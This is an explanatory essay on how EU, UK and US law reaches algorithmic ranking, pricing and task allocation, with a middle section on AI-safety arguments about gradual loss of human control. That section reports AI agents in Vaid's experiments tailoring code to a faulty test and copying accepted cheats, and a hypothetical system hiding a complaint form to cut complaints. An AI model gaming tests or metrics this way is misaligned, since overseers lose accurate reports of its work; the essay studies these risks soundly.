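The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations more on what users say they want and less on how long they watch. That would change the feed's objective, a much deeper intervention than a notice or a warning label. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). TikTok can still contest the evidence, and the Commission has not made a final decision as of early December. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

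Other cases are at a similar stage. In February the Commission issued preliminary findings on TikTok's infinite scroll and other addictive features. A TikTok spokesperson told Stokel-Walker that the findings were "categorically false" (*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reports that in July the Commission objected to the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook, including their personalised recommendations.

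The largest fines under the DSA concern illegal goods. The EU fined AliExpress a record €550 million, after an earlier fine of €200 million for Temu, another online marketplace (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). Temu's case also touches on ranking, because an action plan that the Commission accepted in October requires the company to examine whether its recommender systems help illegal goods spread (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*).

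The TikTok case shows that the DSA can in principle apply to a feed's objective, but it has not yet shown that the Commission can make a company change one. The Commission seems to want a firmer rule for children. Its proposed KIDS Act would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials say the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision.

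### Google Shopping and self-preferencing

Competition law covered ranking long before the DSA existed. The leading European case is Google Shopping, which concerned self-preferencing, the practice of a platform favouring its own products over those of rivals that depend on it.

Google showed its own price-comparison service in a prominent box near the top of its search results. It also used ranking algorithms that demoted rival services, but did not apply them to its own. The Commission found that even the best-placed rival appeared on average only on page four. Some rivals' traffic from Google fell by 80% or more. The Commission's evidence came from internal documents, experiments and data on about 1.7 billion searches.

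The Commission compared how the policy treated two groups of services and measured the effect on traffic. It did not need to show that any shopper had noticed, or that any particular decision about a rival was wrong. EU law also does not require proof that a dominant company intended to harm its rivals, because abuse of dominance is an objective concept. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the Commission's decision in 2024, but said that self-preferencing is not always illegal and that its legality depends on the circumstances, including how dominant the company is and how much rivals depend on it.

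The Digital Markets Act, a newer EU law for the largest platforms, removes some of this uncertainty. It bars companies that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers" from favouring their own products in rankings. There is some evidence that it works. *Recommender Systems and Competitive Harm* (Garcia Pires, Mardan and Tremblay, 2025) describes a study in which the economist Joel Waldfogel examined more than eight million Amazon search results. Amazon's own products ranked on average 24 places above similar products from other sellers, and the advantage shrank after the Commission designated Amazon a gatekeeper in September 2023.

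The evidence on Amazon is mixed. Another study that Garcia Pires and colleagues discuss counted a product's total visibility, including carousels and notifications, and found little systematic self-preferencing in three countries. Two teams studying the same company can apparently disagree about whether there is an effect for the law to apply to.

### Discrimination without intent

Discrimination law can apply even when nobody meant to treat anyone differently. Under EU law, an apparently neutral rule is indirect discrimination if it puts people with a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity or sex, at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. If a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the company has to justify its rule. A company using an optimiser would have to defend the optimiser's objective and explain why a less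 harmful one would not work.

In Bulgaria, the electricity company CHEZ suspected tampering in a mainly Roma district, so it mounted meters there at least six metres above the ground. Elsewhere it mounted them at head height. A shopkeeper who was not Roma complained. In 2015 the Court of Justice held that she could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination because the policy affected her as well, even though CHEZ had made no decision about her in particular. A routing or pricing system that treats districts differently could come under the same law.

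In the United States, the Justice Department sued Meta over housing advertisements in 2022 and settled the same year. It alleged that Meta's systems discriminated, including the software that chooses which eligible users see an advert. Meta agreed to reduce differences by sex and estimated race between the people eligible to see a housing advert and those who saw it. Such a system harms the people who never see the advert, so a rule triggered by exposure would miss them.

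American law has since become a less reliable example. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects alone, although private parties can still bring some of them. In Europe and the United States, discrimination law also covers only certain characteristics. Being a small seller, or a courier who waits in a district with few restaurants, is not enough to support a claim.

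### What general law leaves out

Seller A's prospects under each of these laws vary a lot with facts that have nothing to do with how much traffic it lost.

| Law | What must be true | What seller A could get |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse of dominance | The marketplace is dominant and unfairly favours its own product | An order to stop, possibly damages |
| Digital Markets Act | The marketplace is a gatekeeper and B is its own product | Equal treatment in the ranking |
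| DSA, Article 27 | The marketplace is not a small firm | A description of the main criteria |
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | The marketplace has 45 million monthly EU users and the risk is systemic | Probably nothing directly |
| Discrimination law | The ranking disadvantages a protected group without justification | Compensation |

Somebody also has to notice the effect. Google's rivals watched their traffic closely and had money for lawyers. A courier or shopper who loses a little each week doesn't have that kind of data and has little reason to complain. In the TikTok case, outsiders did much of the early work. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, notes that the Commission's findings closely echo research that Amnesty International began publishing in 2023. The DSA's yearly assessments should reduce this dependence on outsiders, and its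 rules on audits and researchers' access to data may help. But companies can complete the assessments without solving the problem. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) concerns scam advertisements, a risk that "remained largely unchanged" over Meta's first four annual assessments.

Size thresholds exempt many small firms. The argument for exempting them is that a small shop's ranking affects few people and compliance would cost it relatively more. This argument is weaker when many small firms use the same software. If a thousand shops bought one ranking tool, each could stay below every threshold while the tool shaped a large part of the market. The US dispute over RealPage, whose software recommends rents to many competing landlords, raises a similar problem for prices.

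Enforcement is also slow. The Commission opened the Google Shopping case in 2010, issued its fine in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024, and a business can close in that time. It opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024. In *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), the German campaign group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie counts November's announcement as the fifth preliminary finding in those proceedings and complains that there have been no far-reaching consequences. Defenders of general law can fairly reply that the AI Act is slow too, since its high-risk duties have been delayed.

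Some effects would remain legal even if regulators acted quickly and saw everything. Garcia Pires and colleagues report from their own work that recommending substitutes can raise prices in niche markets, even when the recommendations have no systematic bias. Authorities can act against the price effects of algorithms only if they establish collusion or abuse of dominance, and here there may be neither. It is also unclear whether the competition, consumer or data protection authority would handle such a case. Whether the law has a gap here depends on whether these price rises are ordinary market outcomes or something companies should have to answer for. Closing such a gap would require a rule that does not depend on misconduct.

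## The view that unread optimisation can erode human control

The case for relying on existing law assumes that regulators will be able to notice harms and courts will be able to make companies change. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, doubt that this ability will last. They worry less about a seller that loses its traffic because of a ranking than about a society in which AI systems make most decisions, often by acting on one another's output. They think people in such a society could gradually lose the power to change course, even if no AI system tried to seize it.

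### Getting what can be measured

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, presents an influential version of this worry, starting from proxy objectives. Trial and error can show what will persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it is much less help in working out whether he should, because nobody can easily score the answer. Machine learning widens this gap because it can try vastly more strategies for any goal that can be scored.

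A food delivery company might, for instance, reward its software for reducing complaints. At first the software could do this by getting meals to customers faster, but a more capable system might discover that hiding the complaint form reduces complaints just as well.

Christiano expects people to fix such failures for a while by choosing better measures. In his scenario, as the systems grow more complex, the fixing becomes too hard for people, so they hand it to software with a measurable goal. States that slow down fall behind their rivals. People do get richer for a time, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

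Christiano expects this outcome if researchers fail to solve "intent alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. His essay also describes AI systems that seek influence and might cause a sudden collapse, but the slow decline could happen without them.

### Companies that trade with one another

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, looks at markets instead of single systems. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he tells a story about a "production web". Software firms sell tools that recommend profitable decisions to managers. The tools work so well that companies let them manage staff directly, and companies that automate less fall behind. Highly automated firms in construction, materials and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another. Because human-run banks are too slow, these firms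 switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time people agree that the companies are a threat, society depends on them too much to stop them.

The story directly challenges the case for existing law. In it, goods are cheap and plentiful, so competition authorities that look for harm to consumers find none.

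Critch tells the story in several ways, all with the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports, but the companies move to countries with looser rules and the stricter countries relax theirs. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Making one AI system safer would leave the competitive pressure in place, so he wants researchers to work on reducing that pressure too.

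### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people deliberately control them through votes, strikes and boycotts. It puts more weight on these institutions' need for people. Around 60% of US GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictatorships need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders.

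AI could remove much of this need. The closest existing example is a rentier state, whose government is funded by income such as oil revenue and so has less reason to listen to its citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI profits might behave the same way. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay wealthy but make a shrinking share of economic decisions. In the worse one, people eventually struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

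A remedy in one area can also weaken people in another. If the state pays everyone an income from AI profits, people depend more on the state while it depends less on them.

### The shared argument

The three accounts differ in detail, but their common argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems pursue objectives that people can measure, and these only roughly match what people want.
2. AI systems come to make decisions that are too numerous, fast and complex for people to read, so other AI systems do most of the reading and checking.
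3. Companies and states that keep people closely involved lose ground to those that don't.
4. Institutions that no longer need people's work have less reason to serve them, while people who rely on AI systems can't afford to turn them off.
5. Losing influence in one area, such as the economy, makes it harder to keep influence in others, such as politics.
6. People could therefore lose the ability to correct the systems that run their society, perhaps permanently.

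Premise 2 is the one about output that no human reads. Premise 3 concerns competition, and premise 4 concerns dependence.

Premise 2 is the easiest to accept, since nobody could read Meituan's 700 orders a second. Having AI systems check one another may not help much if they are similar. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* points out that similar systems can all make the same mistake, which a human monitor would see as agreement.

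Unread output does not by itself take control away from anyone. Nobody reads the path each data packet takes through a network, but the operator can still replace the software. People could also read every output and still lose control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes organisations that keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, but have no workable alternative if they switch it off. Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives overseers the power to stop a high-risk system, but that power would be of little use to such an organisation.

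The strength of premise 3 depends on how much human involvement costs. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One grows by 5% a year, and the other, which pays people to review decisions, grows by 3%. After 36 years the second company is half the size of the first. If review costs it only 0.2 percentage points of growth, it takes about 360 years to fall that far behind. If a law makes both companies pay for review, neither falls behind the other. The argument therefore works only if human involvement is expensive and governments don't make everyone pay for it.

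### Could owners, voters and customers still correct it?

Tom Davidson, who studies risks from advanced AI, thinks people could probably keep control. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he accepts that people may stop earning wages, but he argues that some will still own capital, which their AI advisers can invest as well as any other AI could. Governments can tax whatever AI systems earn, and customers with money will still influence what companies make. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies have strong reasons to hold on to power, and truthful AI could warn them if they were about to lose it. Because the process is gradual, people can also respond to problems as they appear.

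Kulveit replied in the comments on Davidson's post that ownership and office don't guarantee control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government uses it. Property rights depend on a state that enforces them. Customers' tastes come partly from their culture, and AI systems would produce more and more of that culture. A co-author added that leaders might foresee losing control and accept it in exchange for a hundred years of wealth and power beforehand.

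Another commenter objected that the British monarchy's loss of power was obvious at the time. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave up their remaining powers with such cases in mind. The royal example shows that a title can outlast the power that came with it, but it is poor evidence that the power can be lost unnoticed.

In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave a different reason not to wait for problems to emerge. He said that eventually almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world, most of whom would be AI systems, would oppose a reversal.

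Davidson and Kulveit also disagree about whom the AI would serve. Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the government as an institution rather than any particular official. Davidson asks why the officials wouldn't notice this and change the AI's goals. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power in a few people. Still, when he tried to build the strongest version of the argument, he found it "more convincing than I expected".

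A critic in a LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* reasonably asked for a simple scenario in which every step is plausible and power ends up with AI systems rather than shareholders or dictators. Critch's story comes closest, but it passes quickly over the point at which automated companies stop serving their owners. Christiano objected that a company whose AI was faithful to its shareholders would still use its resources for their benefit. Critch answered that boards would give up regular check-ins with their automated chief executives to keep pace with rivals, and that the companies' decisions would then drift from what the boards wanted. That is possible, but it again depends on check-ins putting companies at a significant disadvantage. A courier or a small seller might also be little better off losing all influence to a few hundred shareholders than losing it to software.

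Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues model only feedback that makes things worse. People also organise and resist, and the expectation of powerful AI could itself provoke serious conflict before the technology arrives. The TikTok case, in which campaigners' research came before the regulator's findings, is a modest example of corrective feedback.

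*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) answers a related objection, that institutions will protect people whatever AI systems value. It argues that institutions can restrain a stronger party only while the losses they impose stay large compared with what that party can produce. If AI remains a tool, the danger comes from the people who control it. A fine capped at a share of turnover, as under the DSA, partly addresses this problem because the cap grows with the company, but someone must still be able to collect the fine.

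### Sellers who write for machines

Researchers can already study what happens when AI systems are among the main readers of a text. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Ethayarajh and Frey, 2026) defines a mecha-nudge as a change in how choices are presented that systematically influences AI agents without making the choice materially worse for people. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with some independence, such as finding and buying a product.

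According to *The Quiet Rewrite*, a summary by Chicago Booth, researchers at the business school analysed more than six million listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers, from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They measured how much information in each listing an AI model could use. The amount rose by 0.143 bits, more than 40% of the largest possible increase. It jumped after ChatGPT's release, then dipped, perhaps because sellers realised that the chatbot was relying on old training data. It rose again in 2024, when ChatGPT Search began to read live listings. Models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba gave similar results.

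Some sellers may have written for AI agents deliberately, while others may have copied successful competitors or used a chatbot to guess what human buyers would like. Ethayarajh connects the trend to gradual disempowerment, because a marketplace could slowly become better suited to machines than to people. So far there is little sign of that harm in the data. The amount of information that human readers could use fell only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant. Listings for art and collectibles, whose buyers tend to dislike AI involvement, hardly changed. Human customers on Etsy still seem to influence how sellers write, as Davidson would expect.

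### Cheating that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what AI agents do after seeing one another's work. The 17 experiments used six frontier models and 20,111 agents, and Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. Agents received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. They were forbidden to tailor code to the tests and told to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In the team experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' code. Software usually marked an entry in this record "accepted" if the code passed the visible tests.

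These results come from several experiments with one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged (it rejected 171 of 172) | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and an honest agent's chat warning | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

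The AI reviewer caught almost every cheat, but a third of the agents that saw the cheats afterwards still cheated. A note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Vaid also placed agents in 12 networks of 256 and planted one cheater in each. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Without warnings, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Warnings from honest agents kept it at 12%. Across all the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

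This is good evidence that one automated approval can set a precedent for other AI systems before any person has looked at it. It is much weaker evidence of a permanent loss of control. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem, and about four-fifths of the agents ran on the same model. Results also varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* adds that, in real incidents, agents that seemed to pick up bad behaviour from others may already have been misbehaving.

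The agents in these experiments broke explicit instructions, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even if every AI system did what it was told. So Vaid's fixes, such as running hidden tests before marking work as accepted, would not address their main concern.

Testing that concern requires data on competition and dependence, which neither study collected. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major company decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Those figures would measure how much control people had handed over, but not whether they could take it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends keeping independent backup systems and human expertise, and testing how to switch to them. A delivery company could test the switch by dispatching one city's orders without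 its AI for a day and recording how many meals arrived.

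## Do rules on automated decisions reach ranking, pricing and allocation?

Someone who loses work or money to an algorithm might look first to the laws on automated decisions. These include Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, a newer British version, and rules in California and Colorado that companies must comply with from 1 January 2027. All four apply to decisions about a particular person, and it is unclear whether a ranking formula or a dispatch system makes such a decision.

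In an invented case, a delivery platform starts giving more weight to predicted delivery time when it ranks restaurants. Restaurants in the north of the city, which used to get 20,000 orders a week, lose 3% of them, or 600, to restaurants in the south. The 400 self-employed couriers who wait in the north now carry an average of 48.5 orders a week each, down from 50. At €5 an order, each courier loses €7.50 a week, and together they lose €156,000 a year. The platform didn't tell the couriers about the change because it had made no decision addressed to anyone.

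### Article 22 of the GDPR

Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, lists the three conditions that the EU's Court of Justice applies.

1. **There is a decision about an individual.** The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but its preamble gives the examples of refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without human intervention.
2. **The decision rests solely on automated processing.** A person who approves whatever the software proposes doesn't change this. The EU's data protection regulators, in guidelines from 2018, look for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. Back-end optimisation meets this condition almost by definition.
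3. **The decision has legal or similarly significant effects.** Cancelling a contract is a legal effect. The regulators' examples of similar effects include decisions that affect someone's access to health care or deny them a job. They think that most targeted advertising falls short, though it could qualify if it exploited people's known vulnerabilities. A personalised price could qualify if it was high enough to shut someone out of a service.

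If all three conditions hold, a company may make the decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

In the delivery case, the engineers' change to the weight cost the northern couriers €156,000 a year, but people made that change, and it was not about any particular courier. The software then offered thousands of orders to individual couriers without human involvement, but hardly any of those offers mattered much on its own. On an ordinary reading, neither the change nor any single offer meets all three conditions.

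### Where SCHUFA puts the decision

The leading case on what counts as a decision is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency told OQ the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the weights secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision and that SCHUFA had only supplied information.

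The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the court's observation that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains the court's concern that, if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the score would be merely preparatory and the law would not properly protect people against it. The court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out, it applies even if nobody invokes it.

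The SCHUFA judgment treated the score behind a refusal, rather than the refusal itself, as the decision. People who think the rules have a gap might want to extend this reasoning to the formula that produces the scores, but the judgment gives them little support. Its operative wording, as reproduced by the law firm Michalsons, covers a probability value "based on personal data relating to a person", and a weight that the formula applies to everyone is not such a value.

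The reasoning works better for some kinds of output than for others:

- **Prices.** A shop that estimates what a customer will pay, and charges that amount, has produced a number about a person and acted on it. This is probably a decision, but paying 4% more for trainers is hardly a significant effect. A hotel that quotes everyone the same rate has made no decision about any one guest.
- **Rankings.** Shoppers rely heavily on position, as the browser experiment on Google found. But the formula that demoted seller A scored products, and the GDPR protects only human beings. A sole trader ranked on personal reliability would have a better argument. A feed does use data about its reader, though the effect of any one ordering is usually small.
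- **Assigned tasks.** These have the best claim. In 2021 an Amsterdam court found that Uber's automated matching of drivers and passengers didn't affect drivers significantly. The city's appeal court disagreed in 2023, and treated the allocation of rides and the setting of fares as automated decisions under Article 22.

The Amsterdam appeal ruling makes most sense if a court looks at how a system treats one driver over time, since a single ride rarely matters. The northern couriers could make the same argument about the delivery platform's dispatch system, but they would still have to link their complaint to the change in the restaurant ranking, which used no data about them.

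The other important judgment, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), concerns explanations. A mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to know which procedure and principles the company had actually applied to their data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because most people couldn't follow them. The court suggested that a company could say how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

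This right applies only to decisions that Article 22 covers. Even then, a truthful explanation can leave out a relevant cause. If a northern courier asks why an order went to someone else, the platform can correctly answer that the other courier was closer to the restaurant, without explaining why the customer saw that restaurant first.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its "Digital Omnibus" package. The new text would list the cases in which companies may make fully automated decisions. It would also let them rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The three conditions would stay, so the proposal would make no difference to the northern couriers.

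### Britain, California and Colorado

Britain has replaced its own copy of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which made the change, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The rules still apply only to decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect.

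The larger change is that companies can generally automate a decision that doesn't use sensitive data, such as health records, if they tell the person about it and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Ministers can also make regulations about which effects count as significant, and could use this power to cover the allocation of platform work. But the Act itself does not mention advertising, ranking or pricing.

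California's rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that "substantially" replacing it means using the output without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if they can interpret the output, examine it along with other relevant information, and change the decision. An earlier draft also covered software that substantially helped a person decide.

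The decision must also be "significant", meaning it provides or denies loans, housing, education, work, pay or health care. To simplify the rules for businesses, the agency removed insurance and essential goods and services from the list and excluded advertising. It also limited "allocation or assignment of work" to employees, which leaves out the northern couriers. Companies don't always have to let even employees opt out of automated work allocation.

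A separate part of the California rules might help more. It requires businesses to assess the risks of certain automated processing that relies on systematic observation of workers, including independent contractors, even when no significant decision is involved. A platform that tracks its couriers could fall under this requirement. But the assessments focus on privacy, and the agency dropped a plan to make companies submit abridged versions. Companies must provide a full report within 30 days if the agency or the attorney general asks for it.

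Colorado's AI law has moved towards regulating individual decisions. The state's 2024 AI act required companies to manage the risk of algorithmic discrimination and assess the impact of high-risk systems. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that the act was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June. In May they replaced it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law drops the risk-management and impact-assessment duties and relies instead on notices, explanations after a bad outcome, and a right to correct data and ask for human review. Elon Musk's company x.AI had sued over the old act. The attorney general agreed not to enforce that act or any replacement until shortly after the court rules on x.AI's request for an injunction.

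The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when software that uses personal data can "materially influence" a consequential decision about a consumer, which here includes employees and job applicants. The output must be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome. The law excludes "advertising, marketing, differentiated product recommendations, search, or content moderation". It also excludes routine scheduling and administrative routing, unless they materially influence matters such as pay or access to a job. It covers decisions about work only if the work involves, or may lead to, an employer-employee relationship, so it again does not cover the northern couriers.

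Colorado's rules address prices more directly than California's. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that California's rules concern only whether someone gets a service. Colorado's also cover differentiated prices that are likely to limit a person's access to a service on the law's list. The list includes loans, insurance and housing, but not groceries or hotel rooms. A landlord's software that recommends the same rent for every applicant would not be setting a differentiated price.

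| Law | Trigger | Advertising | Ranking | Pricing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decision "based solely on automated processing", with legal or similarly significant effects | Rarely | Possibly, if it ranks people | If personalised and high enough to exclude someone |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Significant decision with "no meaningful human involvement" | Probably as under the GDPR | Probably as under the GDPR | Probably as under the GDPR |
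| California | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in a significant decision | Excluded | Applicants for jobs, loans or homes, if no person is involved | Pay, but not consumer prices as such |
| Colorado | Output that "materially influences" a consequential decision about a consumer | Excluded | Applicants for jobs, loans or homes; not search or product recommendations | Differentiated prices that limit access to listed services |

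The triggers also differ in how they treat human involvement. Suppose a loan officer reads a credit score, checks the file and could overrule the score. California's rules don't apply, but Colorado's do if the score affected the outcome. Under SCHUFA, whether the decision is covered depends on how strongly the bank relies on such scores.

Colorado's draft rules from October would presume material influence if a decision-maker reviewed an output about someone and the decision matched it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer may reach the same answer independently. The objection is fair, though companies could rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review. The dispute hardly matters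 for back-end optimisation, which has no reviewer.

### Gaps in wording and gaps in proof

Legislators could fix some of these omissions by changing definitions. Colorado could delete its exclusion for search and product recommendations, and California could cover work that platforms assign to contractors. The EU's Platform Work Directive already goes further for platform workers. A law could also treat a change to a ranking formula as a decision about everyone it affects, including companies.

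Suppose legislators did all of this. A northern courier would still have to show a significant effect, and probably couldn't show any effect at all. Say that a courier's weekly total varies by about 10 orders (one standard deviation) because of weather, holidays and luck. If someone compares n courier-weeks before the change with n after it, the standard error of the difference is

10 × √(2/n)

Researchers usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they rule out chance. For a drop of 1.5 orders, that takes about 356 courier-weeks of records from before the change and as many from after it. One courier would need almost seven years for each period. The platform has 400 couriers in the north, so it would have enough data after a week. In practice it would need somewhat more, because rain affects all the couriers at once, but it could compare them with couriers in a district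 that the change didn't affect.

Colorado's law on prices has a similar problem. A price counts as an adverse outcome only if it is materially worse than what "similarly situated consumers" were offered, and a customer rarely knows what other people paid. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The attorney general could obtain those prices from the company through an investigation, but would first need a reason to open one.

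How a loss is spread matters as much as its size. If the platform's software had taken all 600 orders from 12 couriers, the total loss would have been the same, but each courier would have lost their entire income from the platform and had a strong claim under Article 22.

People who think existing law is enough can reply that individual rights should work this way, since losing €7.50 a week isn't like losing a job. That seems right for a single change. But ten successive changes that each moved 3% of the remaining orders would leave the average northern courier with about 37 orders a week instead of 50, a 26% loss of income.

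## How far does ranking change what people think and do?

Detecting a 3% loss of orders takes hundreds of courier-weeks of records. Changes in opinion are even harder to detect, because people also respond to the news, their friends and other events. Social media researchers therefore give randomly chosen users a different feed and compare them with users whose feed stays the same.

The browser experiment on Google showed that position affects what people click, but it is much less clear that position affects what they believe. Many of the experiments measure affective polarisation, or hostility towards the opposing party, often by asking people to rate the other side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

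### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The largest experiments took place around the 2020 US presidential election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). For three months, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual algorithm.

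This changed little besides the order of posts. Apart from adverts, Facebook's feed at the time could show only posts from a user's friends and the pages and groups they followed, so both versions drew on the same posts.

Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that the chronological feed on Facebook raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut uncivil content by almost half. People also spent much less time on the platforms and shifted some of that time to TikTok and YouTube, which have their own algorithms.

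But Guess and colleagues found no significant change in participants' affective polarisation, views on issues, political knowledge or turnout. The experiment was large enough to detect a change in affective polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2022) estimates that affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or 0.026 a year. So the chronological feed probably undid at most about one average year of that rise.

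Two related experiments on Facebook gave similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that cutting 23,377 users' exposure to like-minded sources by about a third had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes. The other experiment removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds. Polarisation didn't change, but Princeton SPIA notes that these users knew less about the news, because more reshared content came from trustworthy sources than untrustworthy ones.

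### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

Meta was changing the algorithm while the researchers were studying it. Around the election it introduced temporary "break-glass" measures to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) counted 63 such changes, which Guess and colleagues had not reported. In a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election.

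Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 units for every 100. Without a 24% cut, the algorithmic feed would have had about 78 units (59 / 0.76), a gap of 22%. This rough correction is probably too large, because the drop began almost six weeks into the experiment. The two datasets also define untrustworthy sources differently, and some of the measures may have affected both feeds.

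Meta was partly responsible for the missing information. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same collaboration, reports that the project's academic members asked Meta for more details of the measures and did not get them. According to Courthouse News, the project's independent observer told the journal *Science* that Facebook had announced changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely.

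The argument has since widened to cover research with companies in general. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, reject the charge that the academics let Meta control how they coded variables. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* answers that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures, which raises doubts about the data's reliability.

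This criticism weakens the finding on misinformation more than the finding on attitudes. Changing people's feeds still didn't measurably change their views. But the experiment compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta was restricting for part of the study, so it is weaker evidence about the algorithm Facebook normally runs.

### Moving hostile posts on X

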